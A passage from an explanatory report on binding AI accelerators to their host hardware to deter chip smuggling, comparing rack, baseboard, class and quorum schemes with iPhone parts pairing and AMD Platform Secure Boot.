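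Racks have this problem too. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* gives separate instructions for replacing a rack's NVLink switch trays, power shelves, management switch and power management controller, and technicians can swap the controller while the rack is running. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* also covers replacing the power shelf's management module. Apart from its frame, a rack consists mostly of removable parts. A smuggler taking 72 accelerators could easily take one more small module, so a rack key in the power management controller could be weaker than a key soldered into each baseboard. A switch tray would be a better place for the key because it is larger and more expensive, but switch trays sometimes need replacing too.

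A baseboard is harder to hide than a plug-in module, but how tying GPUs to it affects maintenance depends on how the server maker organises repairs. Dell tells technicians who replace the baseboard of an older A100 server not to remove any GPUs from it, so they stay together. In Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard*, the technician unscrews each GPU and lifts it off. If those GPUs then go onto a new baseboard, the repair breaks the ties between all eight GPUs and the old one.

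Tying chips to a rack would avoid some of this, because a technician could move accelerators between trays of the same rack without a new record. Newer racks make such moves easier. According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026), the trays in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 have no cables, which makes assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster than in the previous generation. Thieves could presumably remove a tray faster too. The rack also extends confidential computing across its processors, GPUs and NVLink connections, so it may already have much of the cryptography a rack-level check would need.

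A cluster is the hardest host to define because operators add and retire machines, so in practice it is a changing list of machines. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's processor can detect its own connections but may not have access to the layout of the whole cluster, and that network cards and switches only have information about the devices directly connected to them. Timing is also less useful at this scale. A key server might legitimately be several hundred metres from an accelerator, and the switches between them add unpredictable delays that could mask the delay from a smuggler's relay.

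### How many chips stop at once

Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators and each host's secret has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the hosts are baseboards with eight accelerators each, there are 1,250 secrets, and 12 or 13 fail in a typical year. If the hosts are racks of 72, there are 139 secrets and one or two failures. If the whole cluster is one host, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 accelerators stop together. All three arrangements average about 100 stopped accelerators a year. However, an operator could cover the baseboard failures with a few spare servers but could do little about losing the whole cluster.

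A backup security module would help. If both modules hold valid keys, each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the operator replaces a failed one within a week, the chance of losing both at once is roughly one in 260,000 per year. But a thief could then take one module and half the accelerators, and both the stolen accelerators and the ones left behind would keep working.

Petrie and Aarne describe a similar trade-off for tamper-resistant enclosures, which could surround anything from a single chip to a whole rack. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and deploy, because they do not have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But they are more likely to contain something that needs repair, and an attacker who opens one gets access to everything inside.

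### One machine or a class of machines

So far each record has named one host, but a record could instead name a class of hosts, such as all servers from one maker or all servers that belong to one customer. The record would then contain a class key *K*, whose owner would issue a certificate to each host in the class by signing the host's public key. At start-up, the host would send the chip this certificate and its own signature on the chip's random number. The chip would check both and accept any host in the class.

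This would remove most of the trouble with maintenance. A cloud company could move accelerators among all its servers and keep a common stock of spares without creating new records. Losing one host's secret would also matter less, because a technician could move the eight stranded accelerators to another server of the same class.

Binding a chip to a class of hosts would also remove much of the protection. If the class includes every server from one maker, a smuggler can buy a compatible second-hand server and install stolen accelerators in it. Limiting the class to one customer's servers is better, but only if the customer is honest. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the customer of record was a company that prosecutors say was a front, and such a company could supply as many approved hosts as its partners in China needed. Class binding would work best against theft from an honest customer,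 or against employees who sell modules one at a time.

A key stolen from one baseboard would also unlock all 10,000 accelerators, instead of eight, if the chips accept any of the customer's 1,250 baseboards.

A manufacturer could also combine the two. A new chip might accept any of the buyer's hosts, bind to the first one it is installed in, and allow a few later moves among that customer's hosts. Each move would burn a fuse, and once the allowed moves were used up, the chip would need a new record from the authority. Routine repairs would rarely involve the authority, but a smuggler with access to one of the customer's hosts could still use up the remaining moves.

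### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Apart from the sentence on component pairing, the closest published proposal to binding ties chips to one another rather than to a host. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed this *fixed set* in a January 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that could exempt chips from export controls. A manufacturer would group accelerators into a pod and authorise them to exchange data at high speed only with one another. Connections outside the pod would be slow.

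The purpose was to limit the size of clusters. A buyer's hundred separate pods could not, in theory, work as one large training system without fast links between them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends selling chips in fixed sets for the same reason, to prevent unauthorised training. Five of the eight proposals for international agreements on AI compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also include restrictions on bandwidth or delay.

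According to Ansari, a related idea from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment would limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second. At that speed, sending a model with 70 billion parameters, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, would take about 0.16 seconds. At 1 gigabyte per second, it would take 140 seconds. Ansari adds that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which limit would stop the most advanced training without hindering legitimate scientific computing, and rates restrictions built into the chip as speculative.

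O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe an *adjustable cap* as an alternative. Each accelerator may communicate with only a certain number of others, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that number. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity, and accelerators check one another's identities before exchanging data. They also check the cap periodically and reduce their connections if the regulator has lowered it.

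Neither mechanism would affect a transplanted chip the way binding does. The table is based on the assumption that each server has eight accelerators, which form a fixed set, and that the cap allows groups of eight.

| What the smuggler does | Fixed set | Adjustable cap | Binding to the baseboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one stolen accelerator by itself | It works | It works | It refuses |
| Moves all eight from one server to a new baseboard | They work at full speed | They work at full speed | They refuse |
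| Combines eight from eight different servers | They work, with slow links between them | They work at full speed | They refuse |

A fixed set would hinder a smuggler who buys loose modules from several sources. It could be stricter than the table suggests, because O'Gara and colleagues recommend disabling chips that detect unauthorised changes, such as an additional chip in the pod. But it would not affect a smuggler who keeps each group of eight together. The adjustable cap limits only the number of accelerators, so it would not detect that they came from different machines.

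Limits outside the chip would have no effect on stolen chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these external limits, such as slow cables and physical separation between pods, from limits built into the chip. External limits are quicker to introduce, but they stay behind in the data center when someone removes the accelerators.

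### Which component would enforce the group

Cluster-management software already has detailed information about which accelerators work together, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could enforce a limit securely. The alternative is to encrypt the links, and Petrie and Aarne describe how accelerators could share the keys. The operator declares which accelerators need to communicate. A protected processor beside each accelerator then looks up the public keys of that accelerator's partners, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for permission. It creates a temporary key for outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each approved partner and sends it. Accelerators that are not approved cannot read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, or an equivalent share of energy or board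 space.

With a local table, this would amount to a fixed set. If an outside authority had to approve each new group, it could refuse an accelerator reported stolen, but the accelerator could still work alone.

Nvidia already sells something that resembles a group check. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes a tool that attests every GPU and NVLink switch in a server, then checks that they are connected as expected, and then sets the GPUs to ready. The sample run in Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers eight H100s and four switches. The tool compares the results with built-in policy files that customers cannot change, so it presumably cannot require eight *particular* GPUs and would accept a genuine H100 from another server. It also runs on the host, so a smuggler could choose not to run it.

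### Traffic that goes around the restricted links

O'Gara and colleagues name several ways to defeat limits on cluster size. One is to route data through the server's CPU, which is slow. Manufacturers could make this route even slower by adding delay to PCIe, but that would also disadvantage honest users somewhat.

An attacker could also split the training between pods. In a common method called data parallelism, each group of accelerators trains a copy of the model on different data, and the groups regularly average their changes to it. Only this averaging requires communication between pods. A few tampered accelerators in each pod can relay the data for the rest, so defeating the limit takes far less work than physically modifying every chip.

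The attacker may not even need a bridge if training requires less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models of comparable quality. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that the long-term value of fixed sets is increasingly doubtful, and recommend them only alongside measures that track or limit total computing.

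These are serious objections to a limit on cluster size, but they matter much less for binding. Better training methods cannot make a locked accelerator run. A bridge does not help either, since unlocking one transplanted chip leaves the others locked. So if the aim is to make transplanted chips useless, a group rule should control whether the accelerator can compute at all, not just how fast it can communicate.

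### A quorum of companions

Under such a rule, the authority could enrol *N* accelerators as a group, and each would run only if at least *T* members, including itself, were present and answered a fresh challenge. The sources discussed here do not propose this *quorum binding* for AI chips, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

Nvidia's *Appendix B* lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs each in a GB300 NVL72 rack, which makes 72 accelerators. Suppose all 72 belong to one group, which works only if it has at least a threshold number of members, *T*. A thief could split it into two working groups only if 2*T* is at most 72, so a threshold of 37 prevents a split. If someone removes exactly half of the accelerators, both halves stop. With a threshold of 24, the rack could become three working groups in three different places.

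A threshold of 48 lets the rack keep running with 24 members missing, which is six trays. If a thief takes six trays, the owner's other 48 accelerators continue to work, but the stolen ones will not work anywhere because any group of 47 or fewer is below the threshold. A thief who takes 48 gets a working group and leaves the owner with 24 unusable accelerators. A thief who takes the complete rack also meets the threshold.

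A higher threshold forces a thief to take more accelerators but makes outages more likely. The last two columns show the chance that the group is below its threshold at a given moment, first if accelerators drop out independently and then if whole trays do. Both columns are based on each accelerator being unavailable 5% of the time, which is deliberately pessimistic.

| Threshold | Members that can be missing | Full trays a thief must take | Outage, single accelerators drop out | Outage, whole trays drop out |
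|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 35 | 10 | Negligible | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 48 | 24 | 12 | Negligible | About 1 in 66,000 |
| 64 | 8 | 16 | 1% | 6% |
| 72 | 0 | 18 | 98% | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 37 chips to 48 adds very little downtime for the owner. Raising it from 48 to 64 would force a thief to take four more trays, but the owner's rack would then be down about 6% of the time if trays fail as units. Requiring all 72 would be impractical, because one failed chip would stop the rack. Real failures may be more closely linked than either column of the table assumes, because one fault in the power supply or cooling can take out many trays together, so an operator would want to set the threshold well below 72.

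The rest of the system must also be able to run with some devices missing. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in an NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's AI chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

A rack that falls below the threshold could slow down instead of stopping immediately. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises chip-wide kill switches as too drastic, partly because they disrupt other work on the same system. A rack could run at full speed with 48 or more members, slow down with 37 to 47, and stop below 37. An owner with unusually many failures would keep some capacity, and a thief still could not split the rack into two working groups.

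Quorum binding needs no separate host secret that a thief could unplug or an operator could lose, because every accelerator already has its own private key. To run a single stolen accelerator under a threshold of 48, someone would have to extract the keys of 47 others. To keep the challenges quick, the 72 accelerators could combine their random numbers into one hash, which each would sign once before checking 47 signatures from the others. The signing circuit must work while the accelerator is still locked. Otherwise, after a power cut, every accelerator would wait for the others and none would start.

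Relays are a more serious problem. A thief who moves 36 of a rack's 72 accelerators abroad could connect the two halves over the internet, and each half would then count the other as present. All 72 would meet the threshold and run, even though they were split between two countries. To prevent this, the accelerators would have to time one another's answers precisely enough to show that they are in the same rack, which requires the fast circuits used in distance bounding.

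Replacing an accelerator is also awkward, because the other members of the group do not know the new one's key. For fixed sets, O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how to update the permitted members securely when hardware breaks. For a quorum, the authority could sign a new membership list with a higher version number, and every member would have to accept it and burn a fuse. A member that was switched off during the update would need to catch up later.

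If a diverted group cannot get a new list, each permanent failure brings it closer to the threshold of 48. If a thief had exactly 48 accelerators, all of them would stop working when the first one broke. A thief with the whole rack of 72 could keep going through 24 failures, but the 25th would also stop the remaining 47.

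## What has parts pairing done in smartphones?

*Parts pairing* means a manufacturer uses software and serial numbers to control which parts work in a device. Apple has sold phones with cryptographically paired parts since 2013, so there is more than a decade of experience with what happens when such a part breaks, a thief steals it, or a repairer fits one from another phone.

### How an iPhone recognises its parts

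The strictest pairing is between the Touch ID fingerprint sensor and the phone's Secure Enclave, a root of trust that stores fingerprint data and compares new scans with it. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the factory gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared secret key unique to that sensor. At the start of a session, the two exchange random keys, protected by the shared key, to establish a temporary session key. This session key encrypts and authenticates every scan, so the main processor can pass scans along but can't read them. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) describes the same kind of link in early Touch ID phones.

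This is simpler than the scheme outlined earlier for accelerators, because two parts that hold the same secret need no certificates or signed pairing record. But a replacement sensor shares no key with the phone, so Apple's *iPhone Introduction*, part of its repair manuals, requires technicians to run software that links the sensor to the Secure Enclave again after they replace the sensor or the logic board (the main circuit board).

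Screens, batteries and cameras are tied more loosely to the phone. Apple links their serial numbers to a particular logic board, according to *We repaired an iPhone to see if iOS 18 fixes iPhone repair*. It also calibrates each part at the factory and keeps the results on its servers, according to Apple's *About iPhone Parts and Service History*. After a repair, the phone has to fetch the new part's calibration data. The phone's settings then label the part "Genuine", "Used" or "Unknown".

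This looser pairing used to cause problems even with genuine parts. In September 2024, iFixit, which sells parts and publishes repair guides, swapped the logic boards of two iPhone 15 Pros running the previous year's software. The phone started but showed warnings about unknown parts, hid the battery's health reading and lost True Tone, which adjusts the screen's colours to the light in the room.

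According to *iPhone Repair*, an account by the parts vendor REWA, repairers could get around some of this by transferring a chip from the old screen to the new one, which restored the new screen's lost features. A smuggler who moved a host's security chip along with the accelerator would be doing much the same thing.

### Locks on whole phones and the evidence on theft

Apple introduced Activation Lock with iOS 7 in September 2013. The feature ties the whole phone to its owner's Apple account. A thief can erase the phone but cannot set it up again without the owner's password.

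Officials in New York, San Francisco and London were campaigning for such locks under the name Secure Our Smartphones. In June 2014, they published police figures from before and after the change.

| City | Periods compared | Apple devices | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January to May 2014 with the same months of 2013 | Robberies down 19%, thefts from the person down 29% | Robberies and thefts up more than 40% |
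| San Francisco | Six months after the lock with six months before | Robberies down 38% | Robberies up 12% |
| London | Six months after the lock with six months before | Thefts down 24% | Thefts up 3% |

Samsung phones had no comparable lock for most of this time, so they are a rough comparison group. The New York figures are the most useful because they compare the same months of the year, while the San Francisco and London figures mostly compare spring and summer with autumn and winter. In New York, robberies of all kinds also fell by about 10% and thefts from the person by about 18%, so a general decline in crime accounts for part of the drop. Changes in how many people owned each brand could also have affected the results.

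The rise in Samsung thefts could mean that iPhone thefts would also have risen without the lock, or that thieves switched from iPhones to Samsungs. If they switched, the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting thefts to Samsung owners, and the gap between the brands overstates how much the lock reduced theft overall.

In February 2015, the officials reported that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the 12 months after Apple introduced the lock. The lock probably deterred some thieves, at least for a while. But phone theft in London rose again in the early 2020s, when almost every new phone had this kind of lock. In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year.

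### Locks on parts

A locked phone still contains a screen, a battery and cameras that a repairer can use, so a thief can sell it to someone who takes it apart. To deter this trade, Apple announced in April 2024 that it would extend Activation Lock to parts (Apple, 2024), and it did so with iOS 18 that September. If a phone under repair detects that a part came from a device locked or reported lost by its owner, the phone restricts calibration of that part.

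Android Authority's *Activation Lock is one iOS feature we'd like Android to copy* (2024) cites a user of a pre-release version who said that anyone could press "Cancel" when the phone asked for the former owner's account. The phone then labelled the part "Unknown" but seemed to work normally. The label is a much milder penalty than refusing to work, so a stolen screen may have lost some of its value without becoming useless.

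The police figures are from a decade earlier and concern whole phones, so they can't be used to tell whether locking parts reduces theft. Locking a phone and locking its parts also reduce a thief's income by different amounts. Suppose a dealer pays $400 for a working stolen phone and $100 for a locked one to break up for parts. Locking the phone costs the thief $300, and locking its parts as well can cost at most the remaining $100.

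Apple's announcement gives no figures on how many stolen phones are broken up for parts, and there do not seem to be any before-and-after studies of the parts lock. A useful study would track what dealers pay for locked phones, since the parts lock can deter thieves only by lowering that price.

### How Repair Assistant works

For about two years before iOS 18, a customer who bought a part from Apple had to finish the repair by chat or phone with Apple's staff. The customer had to give them the phone's identification number and the invoice for the part. iOS 18 replaced this with Repair Assistant, a tool on the phone itself. Its steps, according to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* and the repair manual, are roughly as follows:

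1. The repairer installs the part, charges the phone to more than 20%, updates it to the latest iOS and connects it to Wi-Fi. Networks with a log-in page do not work, and neither do those that use 802.1X, a sign-in system common in large organisations.
2. In the settings, the repairer opens the phone's parts history and chooses "Restart & Finish Repair".
3. The phone checks whether the part came from a device with Activation Lock. If so, someone has to enter the former owner's account details.
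4. The phone downloads the part's calibration data from Apple and installs it. If the part is a fingerprint or face sensor, the software also links it to the Secure Enclave.

Replacing the logic board requires a separate tool, System Configuration, which also sets the phone's wireless region. If that process fails, the repairer has to contact Apple's parts store. A board from another iPhone gets the label "Unverified", and the phone may lose features such as Apple Pay.

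The tool can finish some repairs on the iPhone 12 and later, but Apple supports reusing parts from another phone of the same model only from the iPhone 15 onwards. Apple's *Parts Support for iPhone* lists full support for used front cameras, which Face ID uses to recognise faces, only from the iPhone 16.

### If nobody finishes the repair

On most models, the owner can keep using a phone with an unfinished repair, but the new part may perform less well, and Face ID or Touch ID stays off if the repair involved its sensor. For the 2025 model, Apple's *iPhone 17 Pro Camera* only recommends running Repair Assistant after replacing the rear camera.

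Apple is stricter with the iPhone 18 Pro models, which went on sale in September 2026. Their owners cannot use the camera at all until they finish the repair or restore the phone, which normally means erasing it and reinstalling its software. Apple's instructions don't explain why. Perhaps the new main camera needs its calibration data to work properly because it has a mechanical iris. *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye* (Chamberlain, 2026) describes the iris's six overlapping blades, each about as thin as a human hair, which must slide past one another without catching.

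An owner with a stuck blade will probably have to replace the whole camera assembly. Apple charges $249 for the previous model's assembly (Blake (2026), in *iFixit iPhone 18 Pro Teardown Reveals Tiny Camera Iris*). Owners can buy a replacement despite the rule, because new cameras for the 18 Pro have been on public sale since October (Levytam (2026), in *Apple Expands Self Service Repair to iPhone 18 Pro, Mac Studio*), but the rule makes every camera repair depend on Apple's servers or on a restore. iFixit gave the phone a provisional repairability score of 7 out of 10 in September, before it had finished testing how the phone handles swapped parts.

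Someone repairing a phone with a locked part may be unable to finish without the former owner's account details, and Apple will not service the part under warranty or accept the phone for trade-in.

### Apple's reasons

Apple's case for parts pairing is strongest for fingerprint and face sensors. A fake sensor could steal a user's biometric data or help a thief unlock the phone. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024) cites researchers who used external hardware in 2023 to defeat three popular fingerprint sensors in PCs. That attack was on other companies' products, but it shows why a phone should not accept whatever a sensor sends. The paper also warns that unofficial parts could interfere with the safeguards on the lasers in many iPhones.

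The case for locking batteries is weaker. Apple cites tests by the safety company UL Solutions on 33 brands of unofficial phone battery, in which 88% of the batteries caught fire or exploded in at least one test. Yet Apple does not disable such batteries, and instead tells the owner that the battery is not genuine. This warning addresses the danger of buying one unknowingly and lets the owner decide whether to use it.

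iMore's *iPhone parts pairing doesn't block third-party parts from working* quotes a defence of pairing by John Ternus, then Apple's head of hardware engineering. He said that Apple needs to know which part is in a phone, both to rule out fake biometric sensors and to calibrate the part. Apple's stated policy is to disable an unofficial part only where it performs biometric authentication. Its other functions, such as an ordinary camera or button, should keep working. But a genuine part could still lose features under the old system if nobody ran Apple's software, as iFixit's board swap showed.

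### What repairers found

iFixit's scores give some idea of how much pairing affects repair. 404 Media's *iFixit Drastically and Retroactively Reduces 'Repairability Score' of the Current iPhone* reports that iFixit cut the iPhone 14's score from 7 to 4 because of pairing, a year after the phone's release. The phone's hardware was the same as before.

Repair Assistant worked poorly at first. After iFixit's technician Shahram Mokhtari updated one of his iPhone 15 Pros to iOS 18, the phone twice failed to enter repair mode because of network errors. It then restarted every time he tried to calibrate the camera. His colleague Carsten Frauenheim swapped the boards of two iPhone 15s and also had network errors until he switched to a Wi-Fi network without a log-in page. The rear camera and back glass then passed, but the phone reported that the screen and battery were locked to an Apple account,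 and he had to log in to unlock them. Neither man could get Face ID working, and the front camera stopped working too. All these problems disappeared when they put the original boards back.

Other repairers who tried the new system in September 2024 also found that some parts failed to calibrate, including the depth scanner beside the iPhone 15 Pro Max's rear cameras, according to Notebookcheck. Users had to agree to send their phone's identifying data to Apple.

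iFixit's *An Update on iPhone Repairability Scores* reports better results from later tests, in which parts from identical phones worked fully after almost any repair to an iPhone 15. iFixit raised that model's score from 4 to 7 and called the process on the iPhone 16 "seamless". It did not change the scores of the iPhone 12, 13 and 14, because parts from other phones still lost features in them. So how much pairing hinders repair depends heavily on how easily a repairer can authorise a new part, which the manufacturer controls and can change years after the sale.

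### What refurbishers lost

Companies that resell old phones complain instead about Activation Lock, because many people give away or sell a phone without turning it off, and the next owner cannot use it. According to Resource Recycling, refurbishers told the US Federal Communications Commission that between 2015 and 2019 one Colorado recycler, The Wireless Alliance, received more than 66,000 iPhones that were reusable but locked, and so went to scrap.

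That is about 13,000 phones a year at a single company. The figure may overstate how many honest owners forgot to change a setting, because the refurbishers were arguing for a rule change and some of the phones may have been stolen. Still, it shows that an anti-theft lock can cause a lot of working equipment to be destroyed.

Locking parts adds to the loss, because refurbishers could once salvage the screen and cameras from a locked phone. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, told iFixit that every part inside such a device had now been "condemned to death". The refurbishers proposed that they and the manufacturers check that a donated phone was not stolen, and that the manufacturer then release the lock. Apple already allows something like this for organisations that manage many devices, and advises them to keep bypass codes, which clear the lock without the user's password.

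### How accelerators differ from phones

An accelerator's owner may be the person the lock is meant to stop. Phone owners mostly want Activation Lock, and they hold the password that releases it. If accelerator buyers could release their own chips, a front company like the one in the alleged Supermicro scheme could release every chip it bought. The manufacturer or a regulator would therefore have to keep the authority to approve a new host, and honest buyers would depend on them for repairs.

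The technical problem is also harder for accelerators. Apple's software on an iPhone checks the parts installed in it, but a smuggler chooses the accelerator's host and the software it runs, so the accelerator has to check the host.

Mild penalties would also work less well for accelerators than for phones. A phone thief sells to a dealer, so a lock that takes $50 off the price of a stolen screen may deter some thieves. A state or large AI company that buys smuggled accelerators wants the computing itself, so it would still want a slightly slower chip. It could also spend far more than a phone thief on defeating the lock.

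Repair Assistant's early failures are more directly relevant to accelerators. A re-pairing tool that needs an open connection to the manufacturer would fail in the many data centers that keep their servers off the public internet, as Apple's did on a network with a log-in page. The refurbishers' problem could also recur if a cloud company sold old accelerators or went bankrupt without releasing them.

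Apple locked whole phones first and began locking their parts 11 years later, because stolen phones could still be taken apart and sold for parts. Binding an accelerator to its host would lock only the part. Phone thieves may have responded to Apple's locks by switching from iPhones to Samsungs. If smugglers adapt in a similar way, they will stop buying loose modules and ship complete servers instead.

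## Which servers and switches already reject transplanted parts?

Many servers with AMD processors use Platform Secure Boot (PSB), which resembles binding. The processor checks the motherboard's firmware each time it starts, and its main cores stay off if the check fails. In some Cisco switches and routers, the board instead rejects an unfamiliar chip. Both companies designed these checks to stop tampering rather than smuggling, which limits their effect on stolen parts.

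### How AMD's lock works

Each AMD EPYC server processor contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts first and acts as the root of trust. Here it is used to keep out malicious firmware. The server's basic firmware (BIOS) is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard and runs before the operating system. An attacker who alters the BIOS can control everything that loads afterwards and falsify the measurements that a TPM records.

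Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* describes how the company, which runs its own servers, turned PSB on. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The server maker generates a key pair and sends AMD the public key, along with an 8-bit number for the maker and a 4-bit number for the server model.
2. AMD signs the public key with its own root key and returns it.
3. The maker signs the first block of its firmware with its private key. It then stores the firmware and the AMD-signed public key in the motherboard's flash memory.
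4. The first time a new processor starts with this firmware and PSB turned on, the processor permanently writes the maker's and model's numbers into its fuses.
5. At each start, the Secure Processor validates the fused values and checks the maker's signature on the firmware. It releases the main cores only if both checks pass.

AMD told ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, that its processors leave the factory unlocked and work at first with any maker's motherboard. Once a processor has been in a motherboard that uses PSB, it works only in motherboards with the same signing key.

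Cloudflare tested the lock by loading an older, unsigned version of the firmware, and the main cores stayed off. The machine recovered after Cloudflare's engineers reloaded the signed version through the server's management controller, a separate small computer on the motherboard. So a failed check does not damage the processor, although nobody can reverse the fuses.

### Why the processor accepts other machines with the same key

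The lock is a form of class binding, because the fuses identify a maker and perhaps a model, but not an individual motherboard. An 8-bit number and a 4-bit number allow only 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, far fewer than the number of servers a large maker sells.

There is a commercial reason for tying processors to a motherboard maker rather than to a single motherboard. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* gives the example of a $600 motherboard with two processors that cost $10,000 together. If the processors were tied to that one motherboard, they would be unusable once it failed. With PSB, a technician can put them in another motherboard from the same maker.

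A processor can be locked to a smaller group than all of one maker's servers. Cloudflare's supplier signs firmware images made for Cloudflare. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* points out that a maker could sell identical motherboards to several cloud companies and sign each company's firmware with a different key. A processor from one company's servers would then fail in another's, despite the identical hardware.

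AMD's check is weaker in one respect than the protocol outlined earlier for accelerators. The server maker keeps the private key, so the motherboard has no secret of its own with which to answer a fresh challenge. It only supplies a signed file, which anyone can copy. In principle, a processor locked to Dell would accept an imitation motherboard that could run a copy of Dell's firmware. But a smuggler would have little need for an imitation, because the processor would also work in a second-hand Dell server.

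Accelerator makers could not copy this design unchanged. An AMD processor needs the motherboard's firmware to start, so checking that firmware also provides some information about the host. An accelerator's firmware is usually stored on its own card or module, so checking it would provide no information about the host.

PSB also locks a processor only after it first starts in a suitable machine, so a similar lock would not protect new accelerators that a smuggler buys unopened.

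### What happened to buyers of used processors

ServeTheHome found the lock by accident in 2018. While reviewing a Dell server, its staff installed a low-end EPYC processor in it, and the processor then would not work in their other test machines. They could still move processors freely between Supermicro and Tyan servers. The site published a full explanation in 2020, after many readers said they had not known about the lock.

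The lock matters to the used market because recyclers often break servers up rather than selling them whole. A processor from a Dell server may go to someone with a Supermicro motherboard, where it will not start. Even a nearly new processor can be locked, because some customers order a server with a cheap processor, replace it with a faster one they can buy for less elsewhere, and sell the original.

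Nothing on the outside of a processor shows that its fuses have been written, so a buyer whose processor does not start may not know whether it is locked, broken or badly seated. ServeTheHome advised sellers to record which machine each processor came from, and by early 2022 some had begun to disclose that their processors were locked to Dell or Lenovo.

Lenovo confirmed to ServeTheHome in April 2021 that it used the lock in its EPYC servers. According to the site's article *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*, a new processor would work in these servers, but one already locked to Dell would not. By that December, small Lenovo office desktops also had the lock. When someone installs a new processor, these desktops show a message and offer a way to turn the lock off for future processors, but the processor that came with the machine is already locked. One reader with an order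 for about 250 Lenovo desktops tried a supplied processor in retail motherboards from several makers, and it worked in none of them.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) first told ServeTheHome that it used the feature too, then corrected itself and said it does not write its key into AMD processors. It puts its root of trust in its own management controller instead, so the processors can still be moved to other machines.

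These reports show that the lock works and that it surprised buyers, but they do not measure how much it lowered the price of used processors or how many were scrapped.

### Security or control of the market

Dell acknowledged to ServeTheHome that a locked processor would work only in another Dell PowerEdge server. It said that moving processors elsewhere was a "rather limited use case" and that it had chosen to "err on the side of security". Some of the site's readers who buy servers in bulk agreed, including one who wrote that his company spent millions of dollars a year on servers and wanted the feature.

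Other readers suspected that the server makers mainly wanted to sell more new machines and charge more for upgrades. Some argued that a processor in an unfamiliar motherboard could erase its encryption keys and then run normally, which would protect the previous owner's data without making the processor useless. But if an attacker replaced the firmware on a working server, such a processor would erase its keys and then run the attacker's firmware. PSB prevents this by stopping the processor from starting. The readers' argument is stronger for a processor that its owner has deliberately removed and sold.

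ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* proposes a compromise in which an owner could permanently disable PSB on a processor, perhaps by burning all the remaining fuses. The processor would then run in any machine that had PSB turned off. This would suit PSB's original purpose, since a later buyer would know that the processor no longer verified its firmware, but it would not suit export control, because a smuggler could disable the lock as easily as an honest seller could.

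Cloudflare's account mentions another possible way around the lock, an optional fuse that controls whether a locked processor will also accept firmware signed with AMD's own key. If the server maker leaves this fuse unburned, AMD could presumably supply firmware that the processor would run. That would be closer to what binding needs, because AMD rather than the owner would decide whether the processor could be reused. AMD does not appear to offer this to people who buy used processors.

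### Dell and Lenovo's current practice

Both companies have continued to use the lock. Dell's *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2024) explains that an AMD processor permanently stores a Dell ID when it first powers on in a Dell factory. The paper also confirms that the processor is tied to Dell's signing key and can therefore move to another motherboard after a failure.

PSB is on by default in the SR645 V3, one of Lenovo's current AMD servers, according to a product guide that was updated in May 2026 and covers AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors. Customers who order from the factory can ask for it to be off. They can turn it on later, but they can't then turn it off again for those processors. ServeTheHome's readers had asked for this kind of choice in 2020. The choice helps the first buyer, but someone who buys the processor years later still has to find out what that buyer chose.

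The companies are not always consistent about what the processor is locked to. Lenovo's guide states that a locked processor works in any motherboard with the same key, but then says that a processor added later can be used only "in that server". Dell's paper refers in one place to a "specific motherboard", and Dell's *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* (2024) describes the feature as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps". AMD's own statement and the design of the fuses both suggest that the processor is tied to a key, which is a looser restriction than being tied to a single server or motherboard.

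Buyers of used or unofficial processors still risk unknowingly getting a locked one. TechRadar's *One of AMD's most powerful CPUs gets a 60 percent price cut* reports on a new 192-core EPYC 9965 selling for less than $6,000, and gives this risk as one reason companies avoid third-party sellers. It also suggests that excess stock, cancelled orders and a shift in spending towards GPUs may explain the low price, so the discount doesn't show how much a lock reduces a processor's value.

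Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* presents the lock as a way to reduce processor theft, although AMD, Dell and Lenovo give firmware security as their reason. The lock may deter some thieves by reducing the number of buyers. But a thief who steals a processor from a Dell server can still sell it to anyone with a compatible Dell server. There seem to be no figures comparing thefts before and after the lock was introduced.

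### A fresh processor in a locked server

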